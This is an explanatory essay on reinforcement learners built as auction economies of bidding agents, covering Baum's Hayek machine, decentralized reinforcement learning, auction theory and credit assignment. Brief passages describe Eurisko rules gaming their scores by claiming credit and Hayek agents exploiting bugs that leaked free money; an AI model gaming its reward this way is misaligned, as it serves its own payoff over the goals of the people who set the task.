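# Auctioning the Right to Act: The Hayek Machine and Later Reinforcement Learners Built as Economies of Agents

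## What does it mean for parts of a learner to buy the right to act?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn reward. Engineers usually build such a program as a single set of adjustable numbers, tuned to increase total reward. A smaller line of research instead builds it as a market of small programs that bid, at each step, for the right to choose the next action. The winner pays, acts, keeps whatever reward the action earns and sells control to the winner of the next auction. Eric Baum's Hayek machine, developed between 1996 and 2000, is an early example. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) took up the idea with a different kind of auction and proved theorems about it.

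Here "agent" means one bidding part, and "system" means the whole learner, which textbooks call the agent. Chang and colleagues use "primitive" for the part and "society" for the whole. Each agent adjusts its bids to raise its own profit, not the total reward. The open question is when this profit-seeking makes the system as a whole behave well.

### A task with five cells

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses a task small enough to solve by hand. The task has five cells in a column. The learner starts in one of the three middle cells, numbered 1 to 3 from the top, and can move up or down. Each run of the task, called an episode, ends when the learner enters the top or bottom cell. Entering the bottom cell earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0.

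The *state* is the situation the learner faces, here the cell it occupies. The *actions* are up and down. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, usually with a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) that shrinks a reward once for every step of delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

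With γ = 0.9, a learner that goes straight down from cell 1 receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. If it turns back once, it needs two more moves and the return drops to about 0.66. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is an average because in most tasks the same action can have different results.

The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. For γ = 0.9 the Q-values are:

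| Cell | Q-value of up | Q-value of down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 |

Moving up from cell 1 is worthless because it ends the episode at the wrong end. Moving up from cell 2 still has some value because the learner can turn round and walk down. A learner with this table can act optimally by choosing the move with the larger value in each row. Without discounting (γ = 1), both moves in cell 2 would be worth 1, and the learner would have no reason to prefer the shorter route.

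Each entry follows from the entries for the next cell. The general form of this relation is the *Bellman optimality equation*:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

In words, the value of action *a* in state *s* is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state *s'*, averaged over the possible next states. Only the optimal Q-values satisfy the equation for every state and action. A quantity that depends on the whole future can therefore be defined by a relation between one step and the next, and a buyer and a seller can trade over that single step.

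Q-learning, a standard method, learns the table from experience. It starts every estimate at zero and after each move shifts the estimate for that move towards the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. In Murphy's trace on the five cells, nonzero estimates spread back up the column one cell per episode. The first episode that reaches the goal sets "down in cell 3" to 1 and leaves the rest at zero. The second adds 0.9 for cell 2, and the third adds 0.81 for cell 1.

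### Which action earned the reward

That backward travel is one way to address *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. Marvin Minsky posed the problem in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the difficulty to feedback that comes late and carries little information about its causes, so that a lucky result looks much like a skilful one. In the survey's example, only the first of a short series of choices determines whether the run ends in reward. A learner that credits every choice in a successful run will also credit the later ones, even though they had no effect on the reward.

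Today's language models have the same problem. According to *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), current methods for training them on multi-step reasoning spread a single reward for the outcome evenly over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt, including the mistaken steps. The paper proposes going back to an intermediate point, sampling several continuations from there and comparing their outcomes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, treats credit assignment as the central bottleneck in reinforcement learning for language models, one that gets worse when the models browse the web or use tools over many turns.

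Chang and colleagues compare a learner built as one piece to a command economy, because a single central objective, the return, determines every change to its parameters. In their market economy, no such signal reaches the agents. Each agent learns from the difference between its own payments and receipts. Chang and Kaushik (2020), in *Decentralized reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of the same work, explain that an ordinary policy picks among passive actions, whereas in the auction the actions compete to activate themselves.

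A learner can pass credit from step to step without a market, as Q-learning does. A market adds separate ownership. Each estimate becomes the bid of an agent trying to raise its own profit, rather than an entry in a table, and that agent can profit from a bid that differs from the true value. Older convergence proofs do not help much with this problem. Chang and colleagues point out that Richard Sutton's 1988 proof for temporal-difference methods, the family that includes Q-learning, leaves out competition between agents.

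### One auction, step by step

An agent consists of an action it can perform and a rule that turns a state into a bid. At each step every agent reads the current state and submits its bid. The highest bidder wins and pays a price to the winner of the step before. It then performs its action, and the world returns a reward and a new state. The winner keeps the reward and puts the new state up for sale: the agents bid again, and the next winner's payment goes to the agent that has just acted. Its profit on the whole deal is

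profit = reward + γ × (price the next winner pays) − (price it paid itself).

Losing bidders neither pay nor receive anything. The Hayek machine and its successors share this cycle but differ in how agents form their bids, how much the winner pays and what happens to agents that run out of money.

Suppose each middle cell of Murphy's task has two agents, one that moves up and one that moves down, and every agent bids its Q-value and pays what it bids. In cell 1, the down agent wins at 0.81. One step later it sells cell 2 for 0.9, which is worth 0.81 after discounting. The down agent in cell 2 pays that 0.9 and sells cell 3 for 1, which is worth 0.9 after discounting. The down agent in cell 3 pays 1 and collects the reward of 1. All three agents break even, and each balance is an instance of the Bellman equation. The agent in cell 1 never receives a reward from the world; its only income is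 the price of cell 2. An agent with a poor action can't keep outbidding the others, because it loses money when it wins. If the up agent in cell 2 bid 0.95 and won, it would sell cell 1 for 0.81, worth 0.729 after discounting, and lose 0.221.

For the system to behave optimally, the agent with the best action has to win every auction. Chang and colleagues prove that the system's policy is optimal if every agent bids its optimal Q-value and the highest bidder wins. They credit this condition, the simplest sufficient one, to an informal remark Baum made in 1996. The proof is short because an optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q-value.

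Only the order of the bids matters within a single auction, but their size affects other auctions because each winning bid is the previous winner's income. If cell 3 sold for only 0.5, moving down from cell 2 would earn 0.45 after discounting, and moving up would look better as long as cell 1 still sold for 0.81. Low bids in one cell can therefore let the wrong agent win in another. Agents also have an incentive to bid low, since every honest bidder in the example made zero profit.

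### Paying one's own bid

The strength of the temptation depends on the payment rule. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, defines the two relevant rules. Under both, bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins. In a *first-price auction*, the winner pays its own bid. In a *second-price auction*, or Vickrey auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. Garg's lecture notes, *Networks and Markets*, give an example with bids of 10, 15 and 12. The bidder who offers 15 wins under both rules, but pays 15 in a first-price auction and 12 in a second-price auction.

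Suppose the item is worth 10 to Ann, 15 to Ben and 12 to Cora. In a first-price auction, Ben gains nothing by bidding 15, because he would pay exactly what the item is worth to him. If he knew that the others would bid 10 and 12, he would bid slightly more than 12 and gain almost 3. Since he doesn't know their bids, he has to weigh a lower price against a smaller chance of winning. If *v* is his value and *G(x)* is his chance of winning with a bid of *x*, his expected gain is (*v* − *x*) × *G(x)*.

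The economist William Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, solved a simple case of this problem in 1961. If each of *N* bidders has a value drawn evenly from the same range, and each knows only its own value, then a stable pattern is for everyone to bid (*N* − 1)/*N* of that value. With three bidders that is two thirds. Suppose values range from 0 to 20 and Ann and Cora follow the rule. Before he knows their values, Ben's prospects are these:

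| Ben's bid | Chance of winning | Gain if he wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (his true value) | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 95% | 2 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 56% | 5 | 2.81 |
| 8 | 36% | 7 | 2.52 |

Ben does best by bidding 10. Economists call this *shading* the bid. The right amount of shading depends on what everyone else does, so no single way of bidding is always best.

When all bidders shade their bids in the same way, the one who values the item most still wins, as Ben does with 10 against Cora's 8 and Ann's 6.67. But Vickrey showed that bidders whose values are drawn from different ranges shade differently, so the item can go to someone who values it less. If Cora had reason to shade only lightly and bid 11, she would beat Ben. In a learner made of agents, the values probably do usually come from different ranges, since some actions are regularly worth more than others in a given state.

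### Paying the second-highest bid

Vickrey's remedy was the second-price rule, under which a bidder's own bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays. This makes the *truthful bid*, which equals what winning is worth to the bidder, a *dominant strategy*. In *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*, Blum and Sharma (2025) define a dominant strategy as one for which no other strategy does better, whatever the others bid. Their proof has two cases, based on how the bidder's value compares with the highest rival bid.

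Ben values the item at 15, and the highest rival bid is 12. If he bids truthfully, he wins, pays 12 and gains 3. Overbidding at 20 or underbidding at 13 gives the same result. If he underbids at 11, he loses the item and the gain of 3.

Cora's value of 12 lies below the highest rival bid, Ben's 15. Any bid below 15, including a truthful one, loses and gains her nothing. A bid of 16 wins her the item at a price of 15, which leaves her 3 worse off. In both cases, departing from the truth never helps and sometimes hurts. Truthful bidding is only weakly dominant, because many untruthful bids do equally well. If all three bid truthfully, the item goes to whoever values it most, however different the bidders are.

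The second-price rule is also much easier for a simple program to bid under, because the program needs to know only its own value. In a first-price auction, it would also have to estimate how its rivals will bid.

### When the value is a resale price

The argument covers a single auction without collusion, among bidders whose values do not depend on what anyone else bids. The last condition is a serious restriction because an agent in an auction economy buys control largely to resell it, so the value of control to that agent depends on what others will bid one step later. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that independent private values are the wrong assumption wherever resale matters.

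Analysis then has to rely on a weaker idea, the *Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies, one for each participant, where nobody gains by changing only their own. Vickrey's two-thirds rule is a Nash equilibrium. Bidding two thirds is best for Ben if the others do the same, but may be a mistake otherwise.

Even under the second-price rule, a Nash equilibrium can give the item to someone other than the bidder who values it most. Suppose Ann bids 10, Ben bids 0 and Cora bids 20. Cora wins and pays 10 for an item worth 12 to her. The item is worth 15 to Ben, but he would have to bid above 20 and pay 20 to win it, so he has no reason to change his bid. Ann and Cora have no reason to change theirs either. Truthful bidding is also an equilibrium of this auction. Ben wins in that case, and bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy, meaning that no bidder could do better with another bid,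 whatever the others do. Chang and colleagues find that when the value of winning comes from the next auction, bidding one's Q-value is still a Nash equilibrium but generally no longer a dominant strategy.

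## How does the Hayek machine run its auctions and renew its agents?

The Hayek machine uses the first-price rule, but its agents don't calculate how far to bid below what winning is worth to them, and they don't model their rivals. An agent's program never changes, but bids improve across the population because agents that bid badly lose their money and disappear, while rich agents produce altered copies of themselves. The machine is named after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that market prices coordinate people who each hold only a small part of the relevant knowledge.

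### The design of 1996

Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, proposed a price mechanism in which the price of using an agent comes to estimate the future reward from using it. The market then automatically picks the agent with the highest estimate to act next. A new agent can enter the market if and only if its expected utility exceeds that of its direct competitors.

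The entry condition holds only if prices are accurate. Suppose an established agent pays 8 for control in some state and moves the world to a state that sells for 9. A newcomer that can reach a state selling for 10 can bid 8.50, win and make 1.50. A newcomer that can only reach a state selling for 7 has to bid more than 8 to win, so it loses money. Both cases satisfy the condition. But a newcomer that reaches a state selling for 8.60 could bid 8.10 and make 0.50, even though the established agent's action is better. It can profit because the established agent bids 1 less than its action is worth. It no longer can once a variant of the established agent appears with the same action and a bid of, say, 8.80.

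The idea of rules that pay one another predates the Hayek machine. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) traces it to John Holland's classifier systems, in which simple rules bid to become active and pay the rules that were active one step earlier, an arrangement called the bucket brigade. Jürgen Schmidhuber then let agents set their own bids and required payments to conserve money, and Baum added strict property rights. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber note in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* that a rule in Holland's systems computes its bid from its "strength", the same number that rises when the rule earns a reward. The Hayek machine keeps wealth and bid separate, so a rich agent can bid low when it has little to offer.

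Later versions kept the economy but changed the language the agents were written in. Hayek1, the 1996 machine, used simple rules. For Hayek2, Baum and Durdanovic (1998), in *Toward Code Evolution By Artificial Economies*, used a machine language inspired by Tierra, a simulated ecology of self-copying programs. They later judged that language ineffective and impossible for people to read. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) give the fullest account of the algorithm, as used in the third version, Hayek3, in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*.

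### From program to bid

The Hayek machine's main test was a version of Blocks World, a classic planning problem. There are four stacks of coloured blocks, and the first is a template that the learner can't touch. The learner moves blocks among the other three until the second stack matches the template, then declares that it is done. It earns a reward only for copying the template, and a template of *n* blocks earns a reward of *n*.

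An agent in Hayek3 has a program with two parts. One part carries out actions, such as grabbing the top block of one stack and dropping it on another, and can use loops and conditional tests. The other computes a number from the position of the blocks. Both are nested expressions like those in the programming language Lisp, and every expression has a type (integer, colour, true-or-false or action). The types prevent errors such as comparing a colour with an integer, so a program is more likely to still run after a random change.

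Before each auction, every agent runs its actions on a copy of the current world and applies the second part of its program to the result. The number that comes out serves as an estimate of what the resulting state is worth. The agent bids this number or its wealth, whichever is smaller. Put together with the rules for creating and removing agents, the cycle looks like this:

```
for each problem instance:
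    owner = the world
    while the instance is running:
        for each agent with wealth above 10 × W_init:
            make a mutated copy of the agent
            move W_init from the agent to the copy
        for each agent:
            outcome = simulate the agent's actions on the current state
            bid = min(the agent's estimate for outcome, its wealth)
        winner = the agent with the highest bid
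        winner pays its bid to owner
        winner acts on the world and keeps any reward
        owner = winner
    for each agent that made a profit on this instance:
        pay a tenth of the profit, plus a small fixed sum, to its creator
    for each agent:
        pay tax on the instructions it executed
        if its wealth is below its initial capital:
            return what is left to its creator and remove the agent
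```

The winner of an auction usually buys the right to make more than one move. In Blocks World, an agent typically performs tens of actions before the next auction, so the machine has to pass credit along a chain of agents that is much shorter than the chain of moves. There is no discount factor, so the full price the next winner pays counts towards an agent's profit.

### One instance, with the payments

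Baum and Durdanovic also list the bids from a solution to a Rush Hour puzzle, in which the player slides cars around a small grid to free one of them. Four agents won five auctions, and the solution earned a reward of 13. The profits below follow from those bids, before tax and profit sharing.

| Auction | Winner | Pays | To | Receives afterwards | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1052 | 6.749 | the world | 7.369 | 0.620 |
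| 2 | A1011 | 7.369 | A1052 | 9.208 | 1.839 |
| 3 | A1006 | 9.208 | A1011 | 13.741 | 4.533 |
| 4 | A1198 | 13.741 | A1006 | 13.853 | 0.112 |
| 5 | A1198 | 13.853 | itself | 13 (reward) | −0.853 |

The profits add up to 6.251, which is the reward of 13 minus the first payment of 6.749. Every other payment cancels, because one agent's cost is another's income. There is no earlier winner to receive the first payment, so that money leaves the economy. If the first bid were a perfect forecast of the reward, the agents as a group would only break even.

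A1198 overestimated slightly and lost 0.741 over its two auctions, but it survived because it made money on other instances. The agents before it profited from its overestimate, A1006 most of all.

An agent stays solvent only if, on average, the next winner's bid plus any reward from the world covers its own bid. This limits which programs can survive. Baum and Durdanovic note that a person writing rules by hand would naturally give high bids to the rules that should go first. Lower bidders would then follow higher bidders, and the higher bidders would go broke.

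The last two rows of the table also show that an owner keeps control by outbidding everyone else and paying itself, which costs it nothing. Baum and Durdanovic rely on this to argue that all sales are voluntary, a condition they need for profit to align with reward.

### The need for a simulator

The agents can bid this way only if they can work out what their actions would do. Baum and Durdanovic chose puzzles with fixed, known rules, where simulation is exact and takes only computing time. When an agent wins in their pseudocode, the program copies its simulated result into the real world instead of running the actions again.

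This is a strong requirement that Q-learning doesn't have. A robot or a player facing an unpredictable opponent could run Hayek3's auction only with a model of what happens next, and errors in the model would carry over into the bids. The requirement comes from how Hayek3's agents bid, and not all auction economies share it. The agents of Chang and colleagues base their bids on the current state. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), each language-model agent checks whether it is suited to the current situation and then offers a fixed bid.

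In return, the simulator makes each auction a kind of search. Every agent tries a different sequence of moves on the same position, and the machine carries out the sequence whose agent rates its result highest. A good population therefore needs both useful sequences of moves and reliable estimates of where they lead. An agent with a good sequence but a very inaccurate estimate will win or lose the wrong auctions.

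Running every program before every auction takes a lot of computation. The pseudocode reduces this by skipping any agent whose wealth is no higher than the best bid so far, since that agent couldn't win.

### Wealth as a ceiling on bids

An agent's program can return any number as its bid. Without a limit, a newly mutated agent that returned a million would win every auction and pay the previous winner with money it didn't have. The machine prevents this by capping each agent's bid at its wealth.

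The cap could also do harm by keeping a good agent with little money from bidding what a state is worth. Baum and Durdanovic therefore chose the initial capital, W_init, to let a new agent afford any sensible bid. In the main text, they set it to the largest reward earned so far. In the appendix on parameters, they set it to the largest payoff possible in the run, so W_init is 200 in a run with Blocks World templates of up to 200 blocks. The appendix version is more reliable, because under the main text's version an agent created early may have too little money once larger rewards appear.

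The removal rule helps too. An agent whose wealth drops below its initial capital disappears at the end of the instance, so with W_init at 200 every survivor starts the next one with at least 200. The cap can still bind in the middle of an instance. An agent that holds 210 and pays 150 for control has 60 left until it sells. It can bid no more than 60 to keep control in the next auction, so any agent that bids 61 takes the world from it. The owner's right to refuse a sale, which the argument about voluntary exchange depends on, is thus limited by its remaining cash. Baum and Durdanovic don't discuss this case, in which the program departs from the principle. It probably matters little when many agents compete and the next price is close to the true value.

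### How new agents arise

The machine starts with one agent, Seed, which Baum and Durdanovic wrote by hand. Seed only creates children, whose programs are random expressions drawn from the instruction set. It has no money and doesn't bid. At this stage W_init is zero, so any agent can create children for free.

It also means that no agent can bid more than zero. Until some agent earns a reward, the auction cannot separate good programs from bad, and the machine searches at random. To make a first success more likely, Baum and Durdanovic present only one-block problems until the machine solves one. W_init then rises to the size of the reward, creating an agent costs money, and prices begin to reflect which programs are good. The problems get larger as the machine learns to solve them.

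From then on, new agents come from successful ones. At each auction, any agent with more than ten times W_init creates a mutated copy of itself and pays the copy's initial capital out of its own wealth. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix, which covers a variant with special agents for creating others, sets the threshold at W_init.) Because the parents are wealthy, the machine mostly explores variations on programs that already work. Unlike an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, it has no separate step that ranks the agents and picks the best for breeding.

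The creator acts as an investor. If a child starts with 200 and finishes an instance with 203, it has made a profit of 3 and passes back 0.30, along with the small fixed sum. If instead it bids 150 for a state that turns out to be worthless, it ends with 50. The machine removes it and returns the 50 to the creator, which loses the 150 paid to the agent that sold the state. This gives creators a financial reason to produce good children and avoid reckless ones.

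### Tax, removal and the trial of newcomers

Each agent pays a tax in proportion to the number of instructions it executes. If two agents do equally well, the one that executes fewer instructions keeps more money, which pushes evolution towards efficient programs. Losing bidders also pay the tax, because they have to run their programs to bid.

Together with the removal rule, this puts new agents at a disadvantage. A child begins with exactly its initial capital, so if it runs its program and wins nothing, the tax leaves it just below that amount and the machine removes it at the end of the instance. Taken literally, the rules give a new agent one instance to make a profit. An older agent with savings can survive many instances that don't suit it, paying a little tax each time.

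If a new agent dies quickly without ever winning an auction, its creator loses almost no money, and the system suffers little because the agent never acted. New agents do damage when they bid too high and win. Baum and Durdanovic report that new agents often cause failures, which kept the average reward during training below what the population could achieve without them. They measured progress only on instances that no new agent had entered, and they point out that suspending the creation of agents gives the better performance at any time.

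Hayek3 doesn't guarantee new agents a turn. A new agent's own program computes its bid, and if the bid is too low, the agent is removed without ever acting. In their reimplementation of Hayek4, Kwee and colleagues instead made new agents always win their auctions by a small margin. Qi and colleagues likewise set a new agent's bid slightly above its rivals' bids the first time it is eligible to act. This ensures that every new agent is tried at least once, but it interrupts agents that were doing well. When Kwee and colleagues installed a set of five agents known to solve Blocks World and then allowed births, without mutation, progress became much slower, and they suspected that the guaranteed wins were the cause.

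The rule for removing agents also varied between versions. According to Kwee and colleagues, earlier Hayek machines charged every agent a small fixed tax and removed those that ran out of money, whereas Hayek4 removes agents that have been inactive for a period such as the last 100 instances. Hayek3's rule is stricter than either, since an agent must be in profit over its whole life.

### Constants chosen by hand

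Baum and Durdanovic acknowledge that they picked the numbers in these rules ad hoc, trying to choose what the property's owner might reasonably have chosen if given the option.

| Constant | Value used | Other values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Initial capital | Largest reward | None |
| Share of profit passed to the creator | One tenth | Little effect anywhere from 0 to a quarter; one half seemed to cause too much creation and slow the machine |
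| Tax per instruction | One millionth | No established difference between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷, though 10⁻⁷ seemed slower; above 10⁻⁵ the economy could not get started |

An earlier version let creators set the profit share by writing it into the child's code. Baum and Durdanovic replaced this with a fixed tenth for simplicity, but admit that setting such numbers by decree feels like fixing prices, which tends to make economies inefficient.

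Baum and Durdanovic found no qualitative change in behaviour within reasonable ranges of each constant. Kwee and colleagues had more difficulty with Hayek4. They had to tune several parameters and wrote that making the machine stable "still seems to remain an art". The two reports don't flatly contradict each other, because they concern different versions and Kwee and colleagues had also changed some details of the design. But the evidence for robustness is limited. Baum and Durdanovic did only a small amount of tuning, and they could detect only large effects because a run of Hayek3 took a day or more and results varied a good deal between runs.

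## Why should property rights and conserved money tie an agent's profit to total reward?

Agents in a Hayek machine pursue money, and an agent could make money in ways that contribute nothing to the task. Baum and Durdanovic use two rules to prevent this. Under conservation of money, whatever one agent pays, another receives. Under property rights, everything that can earn reward has one owner, who gives it up only by consent. Both rules address faults in earlier systems.

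### Faults in earlier economies

In Holland's classifier systems of the 1980s, each rule has a condition and a message. Rules whose conditions match the messages on a common list bid against one another, and the highest bidders post their own messages for the next round, so several rules can be active at once. Kwee and colleagues explain that, in addition to the bucket-brigade payments, an outside critic rewards useful actions by raising the strength of the rules active at that moment.

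Suppose three active rules share a reward of 12 and receive 4 each. A fourth rule matches the same situation, but its message spoils the result one time in four. The average reward drops to 9, and each of the four rules receives 2.25. The fourth rule gains that amount per round, less its bid, while the system loses 3. The other three can't keep it out, because none of them owns the reward. Baum and Durdanovic describe this as a tragedy of the commons, the overuse of a resource that nobody owns. Any rule can profit by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action does harm. If the right to act had a single owner, the fourth rule would have to buy it outright. It could expect to earn only 9, so it would lose the auction to a bidder that could earn 12 and bid accordingly.

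Kwee and colleagues also object that no conservation law stops money from appearing out of nothing in Holland's systems, which replace a bankrupt rule with a new one that starts with a fixed sum. Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*, introduced such a law. In its systems, called PSALMs, agents bid to carry out actions and can build other agents and transfer credit to them. Total credit changes only through consumption and reward from outside. But Kwee and colleagues note that PSALM3, the version closest to the Hayek machine, does not strictly enforce property rights. One agent can steal another's money and spend it for a while on something useless, and conservation doesn't prevent this because the thief gains exactly what the victim loses.

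Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, approached both rules by asking what kind of evolving population would best organise itself to solve problems set from outside. They compared biological ecosystems with markets. One of their cases was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that evolved rules of thumb. Eurisko gave each rule a score for "interestingness", which determined how much computing time it received. Some rules judged other rules, and in one run a judging rule reached the maximum score by listing itself as a creator of any rule that scored well.

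Lenat dealt with such parasites by preventing certain judging rules from evolving. Miller and Drexler object that this works only if every rule that assigns scores is frozen, which stops a large part of the system from adapting. Banning rules from rewarding themselves would also fail, because pairs of rules would evolve to reward each other. Their alternative is to replace the score with a conserved currency that rules spend on computing time and on one another's services. Two useless rules with 50 units each could pay each other any amount, but if each also paid 1 unit per round for computing time, their joint 100 units would run out after 50 rounds. A group can add to its money only if someone outside the group pays it, so the program doesn't need to identify which rules are colluding.

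Miller and Drexler combine this currency with ownership. In their idealised market, nobody can take a resource from its owner, but the owner may transfer it. They contrast this with forests, where trees compete for light by growing tall trunks. Each tree gains by shading its neighbours, which can't charge for the light they lose. Cooperating plants could instead cover the ground with something like moss and store the energy as sugar or starch.

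Baum's design applies both rules to a reinforcement learner by selling the whole world to one agent at a time. Only the owner can act, collect reward and sell the world. No other agent is active when the reward arrives, so it does not have to be divided.

### Payments that cancel

Conservation leads to a simple accounting identity. Suppose a run has *n* auctions. Let *b_t* be the winning bid in auction *t* and *r_t* the reward that the winner then collects. The winner's profit is *r_t* + *b_{t+1}* − *b_t*, and after the last auction nobody pays, so *b_{n+1}* = 0. Adding up the profits gives

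$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(r_t + b_{t+1} - b_t\right) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t - b_1.$$

Every bid except the first appears once as income and once as cost, so these bids cancel. Total profit is therefore total reward minus the first bid, which goes to the world. If profits are discounted in the same way as rewards, the bids still cancel, and total discounted profit is total discounted reward minus the first bid.

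In the Rush Hour solution, total profit was 6.251, and the prices agents paid each other determined only how it was divided. If A1006 had bid 12 instead of 9.208, its profit would have dropped from 4.533 to 1.741 and A1011's would have risen from 1.839 to 4.631, leaving the total unchanged.

The identity also determines how much the agents lose as a group when a run fails. If the same five auctions had ended without a reward, the group would have lost the first bid of 6.749. But the first three winners would have kept their profits, and A1198, which held the world at the end, would have lost 13.741. The whole penalty falls on the agent that paid a high price for a position it couldn't turn into a reward, even if an earlier agent's move caused the failure. That is reasonable if A1198 could have recognised the bad position before buying. Baum and Durdanovic report that bids stay low in runs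 that end in failure.

The Hayek machine's other payments fit into the same accounts. A new agent's initial capital and the profit share it passes back are transfers between agents. Tax leaves the economy. Over one instance, then,

change in total wealth = reward − first bid − tax.

The agents can raise this sum by earning more reward or by paying a lower first bid, but only earning more reward is useful to the person who set the task. Competition keeps the first bid from staying low. A1052 paid 6.749 and resold at 7.369, so a copy of it that bid 7 would have taken its place and still made 0.369. Competition went much further when Kwee and colleagues gave Hayek4 a small maze in which reaching the food earned 100. All the agents' bids settled at 100, including the first, so the group's profit before tax was zero.

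However, the identity holds for any set of agents, including useless ones. It limits what they can earn together, but one agent may still profit at another's expense, for example by stealing. To connect an individual agent's profit with total reward, Baum needs an argument about consent.

### Why a newcomer should have to add reward

Baum's 1996 entry condition compares a newcomer with its direct competitors. He and Durdanovic later claimed that if the agents accept only profitable deals, a newcomer can enter if and only if it improves the performance of the whole system.

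The argument uses two inequalities. Let *V* be the total reward the system would collect from the current state onwards without the newcomer. The newcomer buys the world at price *p*, acts, collects a reward *r* and resells the world at price *p′*. Let *V′* be the total reward the system will collect from the new state onwards.

The current owner won't accept less than the world is worth without the newcomer, so *p* is at least *V*. The next buyer won't pay more than the new state will bring in, so *p′* is at most *V′*. The newcomer's profit therefore has an upper limit:

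$$r + p' - p \;\le\; r + V' - V.$$

The right-hand side is the change in total reward that the newcomer causes. If its profit is positive, this change must be positive too. When outcomes are uncertain, the same reasoning applies to averages.

This proves the "only if" half of the claim. The other half, that any newcomer who raises total reward can make a profit, also needs a condition on prices. If the owner demanded far more than *V*, or the next buyer offered far less than *V′*, a useful newcomer would lose money. Both halves hold when prices equal values, apart from the small margin by which the newcomer must outbid its rivals.

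The first inequality depends on the owner being able to refuse a sale by outbidding everyone else at no cost. This prevents an agent from taking the world cheaply and ruining it, as the fourth rule could in the example from Holland's systems.

In practice, this protection is weaker than an owner's right to refuse a sale. The winner of an auction has to run its program, so an owner that keeps the world also changes it. For example, once an agent has cleared the misplaced blocks off a stack, running its program again would remove correct blocks, so it values the result low and bids low. It can't leave the stack untouched until a better offer comes. The price it receives depends almost entirely on how accurately other agents bid for the next step.

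Free refusal can also cause the opposite problem, an owner that never sells. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and Long Tran-Thanh suggest charging the owner rent, a small fraction of its wealth for every step it holds the world. At a rate of 1 per cent, an agent with a wealth of 200 would pay 2 for the first step. The Hayek machine already has some protection, because Blocks World instances end without reward after a fixed number of actions, and an owner still holding the world at that point loses what it paid. Rent would make the owner sell sooner, but it would also take money out of the economy, as the tax does.

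### Prices that are too low or too high

The argument takes accurate prices for granted, and a population of mutated programs doesn't start with them. In the earlier example, an established agent paid 8 for control and moved the world to a state that sold for 9. A newcomer that could reach only 8.60 bid 8.10 and won. If the resale prices are accurate, the accounts change as follows:

| Party | Change in profit |
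|---|---|
| Owner that sells control | +0.10 |
| Newcomer | +0.50 |
| Displaced agent | −1.00 |
| All three together | −0.40 |

The seller and the newcomer both gained and agreed to the deal. The system lost 0.40 because control was worth 9 and sold for 8.10, which breaks the first inequality. The displaced agent had a better use for the world, but it couldn't block the sale because it didn't own the world, and its bid had been too low to reflect the value of that use.

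An excessive resale price breaks the second inequality. A1006 profited this way from A1198's overestimate in the Rush Hour run. A newcomer could profit by specialising in positions that look promising to the next buyer but lead nowhere, as long as such buyers lasted.

Evolution corrects overpaying and underbidding differently. An agent that pays too much loses money each time it wins and eventually disappears, along with the income of any agent that exploited it. An agent that bids too little makes an unusually large profit each time it wins, and can keep doing so until a competitor with a similar action bids more. Correcting low bids therefore requires a suitable mutation as well as bankruptcy, and for a rare and complicated action that mutation may take a long time to appear. Miller and Drexler include monopoly among the problems that simple rules of ownership and exchange can't remove,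 and an agent with no close competitor is in effect a small monopolist.

Baum distinguished agents that reason well about prices from agents that don't. The Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (2007), a set of discussion notes on Baum's 1998 paper of the same name, reproduces part of his abstract. He compares his result for rational agents, including those with limited computing power, to the first theorem of welfare economics. That theorem says that, under certain conditions, competitive trade ends in a state where nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off. He conjectures that agents that begin with little knowledge and are not rational can evolve to solve complex problems in a feasible time, and supports this with two working programs. The discussion group raised the case of "agents with good insights but bad business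 sense", which describes the displaced agent in the table well.

Baum and Durdanovic expect the market to make up for agents' lack of rationality. Agents that accept bad deals lose their money to others, so in the limit only agents that cooperate to extract reward from the world survive. But whether a population gets close to that limit in reasonable time depends on how often useful variants appear and how quickly bad bidders fail. The two inequalities determine neither rate, so Baum and Durdanovic turned to experiments.

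### Runs that broke the rules

Baum and Durdanovic broke conservation of money in several ways, including by funding new agents from outside the economy and, more than once, through bugs in their code. Each time, the agents stopped cooperating on the task, and the system learned to exploit the source of free money instead.

If every new agent received 100 in free money from outside the economy, reckless ones would bid high, go broke and leave their 100 with whoever sold to them. An established agent could profit from these sales without bringing any task closer to completion. Hayek3 prevents this by making a new agent's creator provide the capital, so the creator loses whatever the seller gains from a reckless newcomer.

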